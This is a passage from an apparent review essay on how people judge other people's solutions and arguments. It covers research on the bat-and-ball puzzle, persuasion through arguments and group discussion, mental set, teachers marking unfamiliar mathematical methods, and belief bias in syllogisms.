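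Meyer and Frederick propose that people do check their answer, but only roughly, so a difference of $90 passes as close enough to $100. When they reduced the price difference, so that the easy subtraction gave a less plausible result, people slowed down and the success rate rose from 14% to 57%. If the bat cost only $20 more than the ball, subtraction would make the ball $90 and leave $20 for the bat, which is absurd. Similarly, people working on the water jars and the chess positions abandoned a familiar method when it visibly failed.

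### When the answer comes with a reason

Meyer and Frederick's participants learned that the answer was $5 but not why. Experiments by another group of psychologists show how much a reason adds. Several use a puzzle in which Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Most people say that it cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

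Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, asked 160 people online to answer this puzzle and then told them the correct answer. Half of them also read an argument for it. Among those who first gave the tempting answer, 39% of the people told only the correct answer switched to it, compared with 78% of those who also read the argument.

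Some of the people who switched were taking the experimenters' word for it. Only 7 of the 22 who accepted the bare answer could then write a complete argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had read one. People can therefore judge a solution correct because they trust whoever supplied it, so a count of acceptances doesn't measure how many people worked through it.

In another study, Claidière and colleagues told some participants that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered yes, without giving reasons, and nobody who had started with the tempting answer changed it. When participants also saw one argument for each answer, 62% of those who had been wrong switched to the right one. When they saw the arguments but were told that only 5 of the 50 had answered yes, 47% switched. The difference between 62% and 47% could easily be chance.

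In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier collected spoken justifications from students, printed them, and showed them to 42 other students in Paris who had just solved the bat-and-ball problem and two like it. One of the arguments for the right answer pointed out that a ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 satisfy both conditions. Students who had been wrong and read an argument for the right answer adopted it in 18 of 40 cases, or 45%. In the 35 cases where students had been right and read an argument for the wrong answer, they never changed their minds.

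The 45% acceptance rate for correct solutions and the 0% rate for wrong ones are not directly comparable, because they came from different kinds of people. Everyone who encountered a wrong argument had already solved the problem and could compare the argument with their own correct answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well people who have failed to find the answer can recognize a bad argument.

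A small control experiment in the same article comes closer. Trouche, Sander and Mercier changed the question about Paul and Linda to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer now depends on Linda, so "cannot be determined" is correct. They then showed people the arguments from the original puzzle, including the one for "yes", which no longer works.

Almost everyone in both versions had started from the same answer, and both versions gave the same argument for "yes". The argument was valid in one version, where 21 of 50 people accepted it, and invalid in the other, where 1 of 26 did. If these are treated as the shares of correct and wrong solutions that a typical judge accepts, d' is about 1.6 and c is about +1.0. These judges told a good argument from a bad one fairly well, but they were strict and rejected the good one more than half the time. The estimate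 is uncertain because only one person accepted the invalid argument. If three had, d' would be about 1.0. Accepting an argument here also meant giving up one's own answer, which is harder than calling someone else's solution correct.

In the main experiment on this puzzle, 166 people gave the tempting wrong answer, and their most common confidence rating was the top of the scale, "As confident as the things I'm most confident about." Thirty-nine percent changed their minds after a single argument, and nearly all of them could explain why. People with above-average confidence in their answer switched about as often as the others, and people who had thought highly of their own reason switched more often. Trouche, Sander and Mercier suggest that the argument was short enough to produce a sudden insight before people had time to think of objections. A twenty-page proof is unlikely to work in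 this way.

People are also more likely to change their minds when they receive the whole argument. Claidière and colleagues gave some people a complete argument, which covered both the case where Linda is married and the case where she isn't. Others got an incomplete one, such as a remark that Linda's marital status makes no difference. The complete argument changed the minds of about 50% of those who had been wrong, and the incomplete one 22%. Of the 26 people whom the incomplete argument convinced, 18 later wrote a complete one, so they had filled in the missing steps themselves. But more than half of the people whom the complete argument would have persuaded apparently couldn't fill in those steps or didn't try.

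### Discussion in groups

In a discussion, a person who isn't convinced can ask for the missing step. David Moshman and Molly Geil showed in 1998 that discussion can have a large effect on the Wason selection task, in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Trouche, Sander and Mercier report that 10% to 20% of the participants solved it alone and 70% to 80% solved it after talking in small groups.

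Their own experiment with 98 Swiss students gave a similar result on the puzzle about Paul and Linda. Of the 87 students they analyzed, 22% solved it alone and 63% after discussion in groups of three to five. All 11 of the analyzed groups in which at least one member had solved it beforehand adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single member won over all the others, who had agreed on the same wrong answer. The experimenters left out one group that had a correct member but didn't adopt the answer, because it defensibly objected that a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried.

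Students who agreed on the right answer didn't always understand it. Of the 55 students whose groups reached it, 31 could later solve two new puzzles on their own, one with the same structure and one that looked similar but had a different answer.

Claidière and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of seeing other people's answers. They put 226 first-year students in Lyon into 12 groups of about 19, and everyone wrote down an answer once a minute. After five rounds alone, students in six of the groups could talk to their neighbours, while students in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answers spread quickly through the groups that talked, in one case starting from 2 students out of 14. In the silent groups, success rose no faster than it had while the students worked alone. One talking group in which nobody had found the right answer remained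 entirely wrong.

As that last group illustrates, discussion depends on someone having found the solution. Once someone had, most of the others could recognize it and pass it on. In a further experiment, people who had been persuaded wrote arguments for new participants, some of whom then wrote arguments for others. After eight rounds, the arguments were as persuasive as at the start. It helped that the experimenters passed on only complete and correct arguments at each round, but the people who wrote them had all begun with the wrong answer.

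Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked several groups of people to estimate how well individuals and discussion groups would do on the selection task. Every group surveyed, including psychologists of reasoning, underestimated the benefit of discussion, even after the experimenters had explained the correct answer.

### People who rejected their own argument

People in these experiments judged arguments that other people had written, so a low opinion of an argument could reflect its wording or its quality. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having people judge their own arguments in the belief that someone else had written them.

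In Experiment 1, 237 people online solved five short logical problems, each with an unstated premise and five possible answers, and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw all five problems again, each with their earlier answer and a different answer and reason, supposedly from another participant. On the fourth problem, the answer labelled as their own was one they had not given, and their real answer and reason appeared as the other participant's. People whose real answer was wrong saw the valid answer labelled as their own, and people whose real answer was valid saw the most common wrong one.

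Experiment 2, with 174 people, began with an added round in which participants gave a fast, intuitive answer. They then saw the problems again, wrote reasons and could change their answers before judging. The table covers people who said afterwards that they had not noticed the switch.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it was invalid | 66% | 69% |
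| Rejected it when it was valid | 41% | 43% |
| Valid answers before judging | 41% | 43% |
| Valid answers after judging | 62% | 64% |

People were more likely to reject their own invalid arguments than their own valid ones, so judging the arguments corrected many errors they had made when finding the answers. Experiment 2 partly tested whether they had simply improved with repetition, and they had not. The average score was 2.9 out of 5 both for the quick answers and for the answers people gave after a second look. On the problem with the switch, the people in the table got slightly worse, from 53% to 43%. They improved only when they judged what they took to be another person's argument.

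However, the design itself produced some of that improvement. People who had been wrong read that they had given the valid answer, so they only had to keep it to finish with the right one. If people in Experiment 1 had been unable to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, and had rejected both at the overall rate of 56%, the share of valid answers would still have risen from 41% to about 51%. Roughly half of the gain therefore reflects good judgment.

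Experiment 2 also allows a rough comparison of the same people defending an answer and judging it. When they reconsidered their quick answers, they kept 76% of the valid ones and 80% of the invalid ones (d' about −0.1, c about −0.8), so they were lenient and couldn't tell valid answers from invalid ones. When they saw their own arguments attributed to someone else, they accepted 57% of the valid ones and 31% of the invalid ones (d' about 0.7, c about +0.2), so they were both stricter and better at telling the two apart.

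Trouche and colleagues conclude that people reason lazily in support of their own view and more carefully about an argument they disagree with. They compare this to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People may have become stricter simply because they tend to keep whatever answer is recorded as theirs, which favoured their real answer in the second round and the false one in the third. But this tendency would not make anyone better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

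People who had reasoned correctly rejected their own valid argument 41% of the time when the only change was that they now believed someone else had written it and that they had given a different answer. Unfamiliarity can hardly explain this, since they had written the argument a few minutes earlier. If an invented answer can have this effect, a real commitment to an answer might have a stronger one, and a grader who has settled on a different answer could reject a sound solution that he or she would otherwise have been willing to write.

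But many of these people may not have been sure of their valid answer to begin with. In Experiment 2, people who got the problem with the switch right in the quick round abandoned their answer 24% of the time when they looked at it again, even though nobody suggested an alternative. So perhaps half of the 43% rejection rate is ordinary wavering.

The figures also leave out everyone who reported noticing the switch, which was 53% of participants in Experiment 1 and 46% in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, 64% of those who had answered correctly said they noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. The remaining participants had therefore done worse on the problem than the full group, and those who had answered correctly probably held their answer less firmly or remembered it less well than those who noticed.

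Leaving out the noticers probably inflates the 41% (18 rejections among 44 people), because people who recognize an argument as their own are also the most likely to accept it. About 120 people, including the noticers, had given the valid answer, so the rate would be about 15% if none of the noticers would have rejected their own argument. The true rate for people in general could be anywhere between 15% and 41%, or even somewhat outside that range.

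Some participants who said they had noticed the trick may not have. Trouche and colleagues described it before asking whether people had spotted it, and only 32% of those who said they had could identify which of the five problems it had affected, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The experimenters excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed, which made it reasonably certain that the remaining participants had been fooled but left a smaller and less typical group.

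### Whether a tempting answer is a mental set

Meyer and Frederick mention the Einstellung effect as one of several possible descriptions of their result, alongside confirmation bias and holding two contradictory beliefs at once. Their result does resemble the effect, in that an easy operation comes to mind, it produces something that looks like an answer, and people stop there. Subtraction is also a highly practised method, which most adults have used since primary school to find what is left of a total.

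The clearest difference is that the tempting answer in these puzzles is wrong, whereas Luchins's long recipe and the smothered mate both worked. Someone who knows the recipe can accept 23 − 3 = 20 without rejecting the recipe, but accepting that the ball costs $5 means admitting that $10 was a mistake. Part of the resistance in these puzzles may therefore be reluctance to abandon an answer. An expert judging a second valid method for a result already known to be true would have no such reason to resist. The puzzles are a better guide when the expert's familiar method gives a different result from the supplied solution.

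A mental set also comes from a history of success with a method, and most of these experiments didn't measure or create such a history. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, gave people 100 problems of the bat-and-ball type. Some learned to avoid the error, and for them the right answer was as likely to come from immediate intuition as from careful thought. So practice can turn a correct method into an intuition, which makes it plausible that the wrong intuition also came from practice. An experiment in the style of Luchins would first train some people on subtraction problems, to see whether this made them less likely to accept $5.

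The common error on one puzzle in the 2014 article looks more like a mental set than the errors on the others. A stamp collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, but many people say €10 because they count buying the stamp back as a €10 loss. Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 10- and 11-year-olds the stamp problem and two other arithmetic problems. On the other two, 14 of the 15 groups that contained a child with the right answer adopted that answer. On the stamp problem, only 8 of 13 such groups did, and confident children with the wrong answer often prevailed.

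The children who had the right answer could justify it by adding up what the collector paid and received. Trouche, Sander and Mercier think the others weren't persuaded because the story fits a pattern of winning and losing that works well elsewhere, and a correct calculation doesn't show why that pattern fails here. In an earlier experiment with undergraduates, the tempting error fell from 46% to 12% when the story involved two different objects, so that the pattern no longer came to mind. An expert with a well-tested approach to a problem might similarly follow every line of an unusual solution and still not believe it until somebody explained why the usual approach fails.

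None of the participants had spent a career committed to the wrong answer. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note the old suggestion that scientists may be too committed to their theories to accept revolutionary ones. They reply that well-supported theories have spread quickly among scientists, especially in mathematics, where a proof contains the full argument.

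## Teachers and students judging mathematical methods they would not use

Teachers spend much of their time judging other people's solutions, and most have a usual way of solving each kind of problem. Their marking is therefore the closest available evidence on whether having a preferred method affects how people judge someone else's. It also avoids a difficulty with the bat-and-ball problem. A pupil who uses an unusual method often reaches the same answer as the teacher, so the teacher can accept the solution without admitting a mistake.

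Arithmetic and algebra both solve many word problems, including that of the bat and ball, which cost $110 together when the bat costs $100 more. A pupil using arithmetic sets aside the extra $100. The remaining $10 would buy two balls, so each costs $5:

110 − 100 = 10

10 ÷ 2 = 5

A pupil using algebra calls the price of the ball x:

x + (x + 100) = 110

2x = 10

x = 5

Both pupils do the same subtraction and division. The algebra shows why the last step is to halve, while the reader of the arithmetic has to work out what the $10 stands for. A teacher in a hurry might see 110 − 100 = 10, take it for the usual mistake and stop reading.

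On other problems algebra has a clear advantage. Suppose a mother is 37 and her daughter is 7, and pupils are asked when the mother will be three times as old as her daughter. Algebra gives 37 + x = 3(7 + x), so 16 = 2x and the answer is 8 years. There is a neat solution by arithmetic, but no routine for finding it. A pupil has to notice that the mother is always 30 years older, and that this gap will be twice the daughter's age when the mother is three times as old. The daughter will then be 15, which is 8 years from now.

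### Future teachers who preferred algebra

*The Impact of Preservice Teachers' Content Knowledge on Their Evaluation of Students' Strategies* (Van Dooren, Verschaffel and Onghena, 2002) compared how future teachers in Flanders solved word problems with how they evaluated students' solutions to such problems. The study included future primary and secondary school teachers, at both the beginning and the end of their training.

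The future secondary teachers clearly preferred algebra, both in their own work and in their evaluations, even when arithmetic seemed the more obvious choice. Some of the future primary teachers used only arithmetic and often failed on the difficult problems, while others adapted their method to the problem. As a group, the future primary teachers adapted their evaluations to the problem better than the future secondary teachers did.

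That last result counts against the idea that more mathematical training produces fairer judges. The future secondary teachers presumably knew more algebra but were less ready to recognize when a problem didn't need it. But the result doesn't show that people can fairly judge methods they can't use. The primary group included people who switched easily between methods, and they may account for the group's better evaluations.

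The match between solving and evaluating also doesn't show that one caused the other. The future teachers already had their preference for algebra before Van Dooren and colleagues studied them. Someone who believes that pupils ought to learn algebra will tend both to use it and to reward it, so this belief could explain the match even if the habit of solving problems by algebra had no effect on the marking.

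### Three reasons for a lower mark

The arithmetic solution to the bat-and-ball problem uses a subtraction and a halving. A teacher who can't tell why the halving is justified might suspect that the pupil got the right answer by luck, and mark the solution down.

A teacher who understands every step of an arithmetic solution might still think less of it than of an algebraic one, because algebra can seem more mathematical, or more like a method and less like a trick. Such a teacher would agree that the arithmetic is correct but give it 7 out of 10 and the algebra 10.

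Or the teacher may be marking to encourage pupils to practise writing equations on easy problems, since they will soon meet problems like the one about the mother and daughter. If the teacher has told the class to use algebra, a lower mark for arithmetic is reasonable. If not, the lower mark may be unfair, but the teacher has not misunderstood the solution.

These reasons lead to different behaviour once some of the unfamiliar solutions are wrong, or once the marking instructions change.

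| Reason for the lower mark | Correct unfamiliar solution | Flawed unfamiliar solution | What should raise the mark for the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher doesn't follow it | Teacher may reject it | Teacher may accept it | A fuller explanation of the steps |
| The teacher values it less | Teacher accepts it but gives a lower mark | Teacher finds the flaw | A separate mark for correctness |
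| The teacher has a teaching goal | Teacher accepts it but gives a lower mark | Teacher finds the flaw | Instructions that set a different goal |

Of the reasons a teacher might give an unfamiliar solution a poor mark, only a failure to follow it lowers the teacher's sensitivity, the ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A teacher who gives a poor mark for one of the other reasons could still have perfect sensitivity.

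In the Flemish study, failure to follow the arithmetic probably doesn't explain the future secondary teachers' marks on the easier problems, because people training to teach mathematics can follow a subtraction and a halving. Failure to follow the solution is a more plausible explanation for the marks of future primary teachers who used only arithmetic, if they had to mark algebraic solutions to problems they couldn't solve.

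It is much harder to tell whether a teacher has a low opinion of arithmetic or is trying to promote algebra, because both produce the same mark. If the teacher also uses algebra when solving problems alone, with no pupils to instruct, that suggests some personal preference. But the teacher may be setting an example or doing what the course expects.

For *Teachers' Views about Multiple Strategies in Middle and High School Mathematics*, Lynch and Star interviewed 13 experienced teachers and surveyed 79. They found that these teachers' views on teaching several strategies differed in important ways from the views usually associated with primary schools. The difference between future primary and secondary teachers in Flanders could therefore partly reflect different teaching aims. But teachers' stated aims are not independent evidence, since someone with a strong habit can easily find an educational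 reason for it.

### When the usual calculation gives the wrong answer

A teaching goal is a weaker excuse when the familiar method gives a wrong answer. In an invented example, a carpenter has three 2.5-metre planks and wants to know how many 1-metre shelves they will make. The usual school calculation is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, perhaps rounded down to 7. But each plank yields only two shelves, with half a metre left over, so the answer is 6.

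Verschaffel, De Corte and Borghart (1997) gave 14 word problems to a large group of student-teachers from three training institutes in Flanders. For half of the problems, a routine calculation ignored something about the real world. The student-teachers solved each problem and then evaluated four different answers from pupils. They strongly tended to leave real-world knowledge out of both their own solutions and their evaluations.

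This looks more like the effect of a mental set than the preference for algebra does. Years of school exercises teach people to find the numbers in a word problem and calculate with them. A student-teacher who does this with the planks, and then prefers one pupil's 7.5 to another's 6, has misjudged the solution, not just expressed a taste in methods. The answer 6 is also not hard to follow, particularly if the pupil mentions the leftover wood.

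However, the student-teachers may have been following a convention. Pupils are supposed to ignore practical details in many exercises, so a student-teacher might reject 6 because they judged that the question was meant as a multiplication exercise. This resembles the complaint of Luchins's participant that nobody had taught the short method, but here following the convention gives an answer the carpenter can't use.

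Every student-teacher had also just worked out an answer before seeing the pupils' answers, and people who have committed to an answer check it less well. Long-standing habit and an answer they had just written would both favour the routine calculation. To separate the two effects, some student-teachers would have to evaluate the pupils' answers without solving the problems first.

### Marking correct but unusual solutions

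In most classroom marking, both methods give the right answer, and the teacher has to decide how much the difference between them should count. Bingolbali (2011), in *Multiple Solutions to Problems in Mathematics Teaching*, gave about 500 classroom teachers questionnaires that included different student solutions to the same problem. On the two questions Bingolbali analyzed, the teachers did not value different solutions and had difficulty grading them.

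Some difficulty is likely because a single mark has to cover several things. *An Investigation of How Teachers Score* reviews research in which teachers' beliefs and value judgments strongly influenced their grades, and teachers combined subjective and objective factors in what some researchers have called a "hodgepodge". There is also no agreed standard for a good method. Garcia Coppersmith and Star (2022) point out in *A Complicated Relationship* that even mathematicians disagree about how to define elegance objectively, although they widely agree that it goes with choosing an appropriate method.

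Teachers also disagree about work that is not especially unusual. Morgan and Watson describe two studies in England, one of teachers' informal assessments in class and one of how they evaluated students' written answers to mathematics problems. In both, different teachers interpreted broadly similar work differently. A wide spread of marks for an unusual solution is therefore not enough to show that its unfamiliarity affected the marking. The marks would have to vary more, or be lower on average, than those for a conventional solution of the same quality.

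Calling a correct solution wrong is a clearer error than giving it a low mark. Jóelsdóttir, Errebo-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Danish preservice teachers' solving of linear equations*, cite 2019 research by Buchbinder and colleagues in which correct alternative solutions to equations were judged incorrect. They attribute these errors to the emphasis in American teaching on a standard five-step procedure, in which the solver removes the brackets, simplifies each side, moves the unknowns to one side and the numbers to the other, simplifies again, and divides.

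One equation that researchers have used to study shortcuts is 7(x − 2) = 3(x − 2) + 16. The standard procedure gives

7x − 14 = 3x − 6 + 16

7x − 14 = 3x + 10

4x = 24

x = 6

A student who treats the bracket as a single object can subtract three of them from both sides:

4(x − 2) = 16

x − 2 = 4

x = 6

The shortcut skips the first of the standard procedure's five steps, removing the brackets. A teacher who marks by looking for the five steps will find one missing, while a teacher who tests the answer, 6, will find that both sides equal 28. Whether a teacher falsely rejects the shortcut may therefore depend more on what the teacher checks than on any attachment to the standard method.

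Checking the final answer protects a correct solution, but it leaves open whether the method would work on other problems. Suppose a pupil divides 8/15 by 2/3 by dividing the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately:

(8 ÷ 2)/(15 ÷ 3) = 4/5

Most people learn to turn the second fraction over and multiply, which also gives 4/5. The pupil's method always works too, although it can leave fractions inside the fraction when the numbers don't divide evenly. A teacher who had never seen it might think it worked here by coincidence. To find out that it always works, the teacher has to do some mathematics that isn't in the pupil's answer or the usual method.

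Zambak and Magiera (2018), in *Pre-service K-8 Teachers' Professional Noticing and Strategy Evaluation Skills*, cite several studies in which primary teachers had trouble deciding whether an unconventional strategy was valid. They studied 34 future teachers at an American university, all taking a course that regularly discussed pupils' work. In two tasks, the future teachers read three or four pupils' strategies for multiplying or dividing fractions and explained whether each was valid. In two others, they described what they noticed in a pupil's work and how they would respond.

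In one of these noticing tasks, a pupil had to multiply 3⅔ by 2⅕. The pupil multiplied the whole numbers to get 6 and the fractions to get 2/15, then added the results to get 6 2/15. The right answer is 8 1/15, because each whole number also has to multiply the other number's fraction. One future teacher identified the two missing products and proposed an area diagram to show where they came from. Someone who only converted the numbers to 11/3 and 11/5 and multiplied would have known that the answer was wrong, but not how close the pupil's method was to a sound one.

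Zambak and Magiera found that future teachers who noticed more of the important mathematics in pupils' work were also better at judging whether strategies were valid. This fits the idea that teachers misjudge unusual solutions because they don't understand them. The finding is only a correlation, though, and people who are better at mathematics may simply do well at both tasks. The study also did not compare strategies the participants would have used with ones they would not, so the result applies to judging pupils' reasoning in general.

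### Gaps, examples and proofs

Teachers can also be too generous. Zambak and Magiera describe a 2007 study by Morris, in which future teachers judged mathematical arguments that pupils had made in class discussions. The future teachers rarely asked whether an argument was logically valid. They filled gaps in the reasoning with their own understanding of the pupils' ideas, and how confident a pupil seemed often influenced their judgments.

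A teacher who fills in gaps in pupils' solutions could put unfamiliar methods at a disadvantage without having anything against them. Suppose two pupils each leave out a step, one in the standard method and one in an unusual method. The teacher supplies the first missing step without thinking but doesn't know what the second should be. The teacher then accepts the first solution and rejects the second, believing that both were held to the same standard. Morris's study did not make this comparison, but it did find the gap-filling that would produce the difference.

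Teachers may also favour a familiar kind of argument over a more rigorous one. To show that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, a pupil might offer 3 + 5 = 8, 7 + 9 = 16 and 11 + 13 = 24, which doesn't prove the general claim. Another pupil might prove it by writing the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, which add up to 2(a + b + 1), an even number whatever whole numbers a and b are. Zambak and Magiera review research showing that teachers often check arguments by trying examples, and often find arguments from examples more convincing and easier for students to understand. In one study, primary teachers tended to favour arguments with several examples over those that covered the general case.

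A false rule can hold for many examples. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. A teacher who accepted the first 40 cases as proof would make a false acceptance, and one who marked down a correct general argument for lacking examples would undervalue a better solution. But teachers who prefer examples for their pupils may know that examples don't prove a rule. Calling an argument "easier for students to understand" is a judgment about teaching, and it can be true of an invalid argument.

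Researchers do not yet know much about what future teachers are judging when they assess a solution. In *Dimensions of Pre-service Teachers' Diagnostic Judgements of Student Solutions*, Laschke, Jenßen and Rösken-Winter (2022) say it is an open question how future teachers judge student solutions and how those judgments are structured. So a low mark could reflect doubts about whether the solution is valid, how it is presented or what the pupil has learned.

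### Reading the same four lines in different ways

A familiar method can also affect how someone reads a solution without changing the verdict. Jóelsdóttir and colleagues describe a series of studies in which future teachers saw a solved equation with no explanation and had to explain it to an imaginary student who had missed the lesson:

x + 5 = 4x − 1

5 = 3x − 1

6 = 3x

2 = x

The solution ends with the unknown on the right, where many people don't expect it. A reader can also explain each step in two ways. For example, the x on the left of the first line disappears because the solver either moved it to the other side and changed its sign or subtracted x from both sides.

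Most Greek and Greek-Cypriot future teachers explained the solution by moving terms to the other side. About a third of first-year students in Sweden gave that explanation, and about twice as many described doing the same thing to both sides. Two-fifths of the Swedish students who began with moving terms switched to the other explanation. Future teachers in Norway tended to move terms for addition or subtraction and to operate on both sides for multiplication or division.

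These future teachers all read the same lines but explained them using what they had learned. That did no harm here, because both explanations are correct and lead to the same next line. The shortcut for 7(x − 2) = 3(x − 2) + 16 also allows both explanations, but only if the reader sees that x − 2 can be moved or subtracted as a unit. Someone who thinks only a single number or a single x can be moved might find no rule that permits the step. None of these studies asked participants to judge the solution, so they can't show how often such a reader would reject it.

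In their own study, Jóelsdóttir and colleagues asked 50 Danish students, in the first mathematics class of their teacher training, to solve four equations that allowed shortcuts, and then to solve each again in as many other ways as they could. The researchers supplied no solutions. The first two equations contained only whole numbers, while the last two also contained fractions or decimals.

| Equation | Students who attempted it | First solutions with a shortcut | First solutions that were correct |
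|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole numbers) | 49 | 3 | 88% |
| 2 (whole numbers) | 47 | 2 | 74% |
| 3 (fractions or decimals) | 44 | 16 | 43% |
| 4 (fractions or decimals) | 38 | 20 | 71% |

Students used a shortcut in 5 of 96 first solutions to the whole-number equations and in 36 of 82 to the others. Jóelsdóttir and colleagues think the first two equations looked familiar, which led students towards the standard method. As with the water jars, people apparently looked for another method when the usual one became uncomfortable. But the equations also differed in other ways, and some shortcuts may have been easier to see.

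Asking the students for another method helped only a little. Seven of the later solutions to the first equation used the shortcut, so at least 40 of the 50 students never produced it. If a future pupil used the shortcut, most of these students would be marking a method they had not thought of themselves. They might well recognize it as correct, just as chess experts accepted a short mate that most of those experts would probably have missed.

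### A habit created by the order of the problems

The teachers in these studies already had preferences, so it is hard to know where they came from. Marci DeCaro, a psychologist at the University of Louisville, created a preference experimentally in *Inducing mental set constrains procedural flexibility and conceptual understanding in mathematics* (2016), with 41 undergraduates in one experiment and 87 fifth and sixth graders in another.

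All of them solved two kinds of problem. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + _, the two sides share no number, so the solver has to add the left side and subtract 3, which gives 18. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + _, the 7 appears on both sides. The same method gives 21 − 7 = 14, but the solver can also ignore the two 7s and add 5 + 9.

One group began with problems that required the longer method, and the other began with problems that allowed the shortcut. People who began with the longer method were less likely to use the shortcut when it was available. On a later test, they also showed less procedural flexibility and less understanding of what the equals sign means in such problems.

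The two groups did the same problems, so the difference came from the order, but it is less clear which order was responsible. Starting with the longer method may have blocked the shortcut, or starting with the shortcut may have drawn attention to the structure of the problems and taught people something useful. Either way, a few practice problems changed how people approached the mathematics beyond the practice itself.

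Whether it changed how they judged methods depends on what a flexibility test contains. *The Performance of Learners' Strategic Flexibility and Its Relationship with External Factors*, a survey of Chinese high-school students, divides flexibility into four parts, a division it attributes to the education researcher Jon Star and others: knowing several strategies, understanding which is best, using several strategies, and using the best one. A person can lose flexibility by failing to think of a second method, by misjudging which method is better, or by sticking with a method despite knowing a better one. Only the second of these is a failure of judgment, and even that need not involve a supplied solution, because people taking a test may be comparing methods they thought of themselves.

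DeCaro's main result, the less frequent use of the shortcut, therefore concerns finding and using a method. The lower flexibility score could reflect worse judgment but doesn't establish it. The worse understanding of the equals sign suggests worse judgment more strongly, because someone who doesn't see the two sides as equal quantities can't see why the 7s can be dropped, and might doubt the shortcut even after someone else pointed it out.

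### Knowing the better method and not using it

Students who keep to a standard method may already know a better one. In *Measures of Potential Flexibility and Practical Flexibility in Equation Solving*, Xu and colleagues (2017) gave Chinese seventh-graders 12 equations that allowed shortcuts, and asked them to solve each one and then solve it again in other ways. According to a summary by Jóelsdóttir and colleagues, the vast majority solved most of the equations, many fewer recognized the shortcuts, and fewer still used them as their first choice. Finnish eleventh-graders showed much the same pattern in a later study.

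Xu and colleagues distinguish potential flexibility from practical flexibility. The 2018 study *Turning Potential Flexibility Into Flexible Performance* defines potential flexibility as the ability to come up with several strategies and choose the most suitable. Practical flexibility is what students show when they simply solve a problem, and it is generally lower.

From the first solutions alone, an observer would conclude that many students thought the standard method was best, but some of them could produce the shortcut when asked for another way. The ten people who ignored Pope-Caldwell and Washburn's shortcut may have been in a similar position.

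However, the students who produced the shortcut had found it themselves, so they presumably understood it best. The equation-solving results don't show whether students who never thought of it would judge it as favourably if someone showed it to them.

Xu and colleagues did not interview their students, and they leave open why the students kept to standard strategies when they knew others. The 2018 study looked at self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do something, and suggests that changing students' beliefs may help them use the flexibility they have. A student may agree that a shortcut is better but still doubt that they can carry it out without a mistake.

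That caution can be sensible. Garcia Coppersmith and Star describe the advantages of standard methods, which work on a wide range of problems and which practised students can carry out with little attention, leaving more for the rest of the problem. These methods may also demand less of memory during a stressful test. But a shortcut usually has fewer steps where a student can go wrong, and using one may make the student look more carefully at the problem.

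Which argument holds seems to depend on the problem and the circumstances. Garcia Coppersmith and Star had 413 American high-school students solve five problems, then solve each again by a different method. Accuracy differed between standard and better methods, and the size or direction of that difference depended on whether students were solving the problem for the first or second time.

Two of their examples show why a general preference for either kind of method would be a mistake. To add 146 + 12 − 46 + 88, it clearly helps to notice that 146 − 46 and 12 + 88 both make 100. For 3(x − 4) − 15x = −72, the standard method gives −12x = −60, and dividing everything by 3 first gives −4x = −20. Both lead to x = 5. The second method gives smaller numbers, but that hardly justifies the effort of looking for it. A teacher who gave the two solutions equal marks, or who advised a nervous student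 to use the standard method, would have judged them well.

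## Syllogisms: believable conclusions when people judge and when they produce

Teachers who mark down an unusual method usually agree with the pupil's answer, but how believable an answer is can also sway a judge. Psychologists have mostly studied this effect, called belief bias, with syllogisms, in which two premises lead to a conclusion. Experimenters can also use syllogisms to compare judging and producing directly, by asking some people to judge a supplied conclusion and others to produce one from the same premises.

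A syllogism is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. The premises don't actually have to be true. If all mammals can walk and all whales are mammals, it follows that all whales can walk, although no whale can.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, paired the same conclusions with premises that supported them and with premises that did not. The table shows one of their sets of arguments (with "cheap" in place of "inexpensive") and how often people accepted each type in three experiments.

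| Type | Premises | Conclusion | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
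| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The premises in the third row guarantee only that the cheap cigarettes are not addictive. Every addictive thing could still be an expensive cigarette, and then the conclusion would be false. Readers know that things other than cigarettes are addictive, but that knowledge comes from outside the argument.

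In the first experiment, 24 students each judged one argument of every type, with the premises inside a short passage written like a news article. In the second, with 64 students, one group saw the premises without the passage, and the results were much the same. In the third, 32 students were told twice that "yes" was right only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage. They were still right only 43% of the time when logic and belief conflicted, compared with 97% when the two agreed.

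Evans and colleagues also ruled out an explanation that earlier research had left open. Someone who misreads "all A are B" as "all B are A" can reach a wrong verdict by sound reasoning, whatever they believe about the conclusion. The researchers used statements of the form "no A are B" and "some A are B", which mean the same when A and B are swapped, so this misreading could not have caused the errors.

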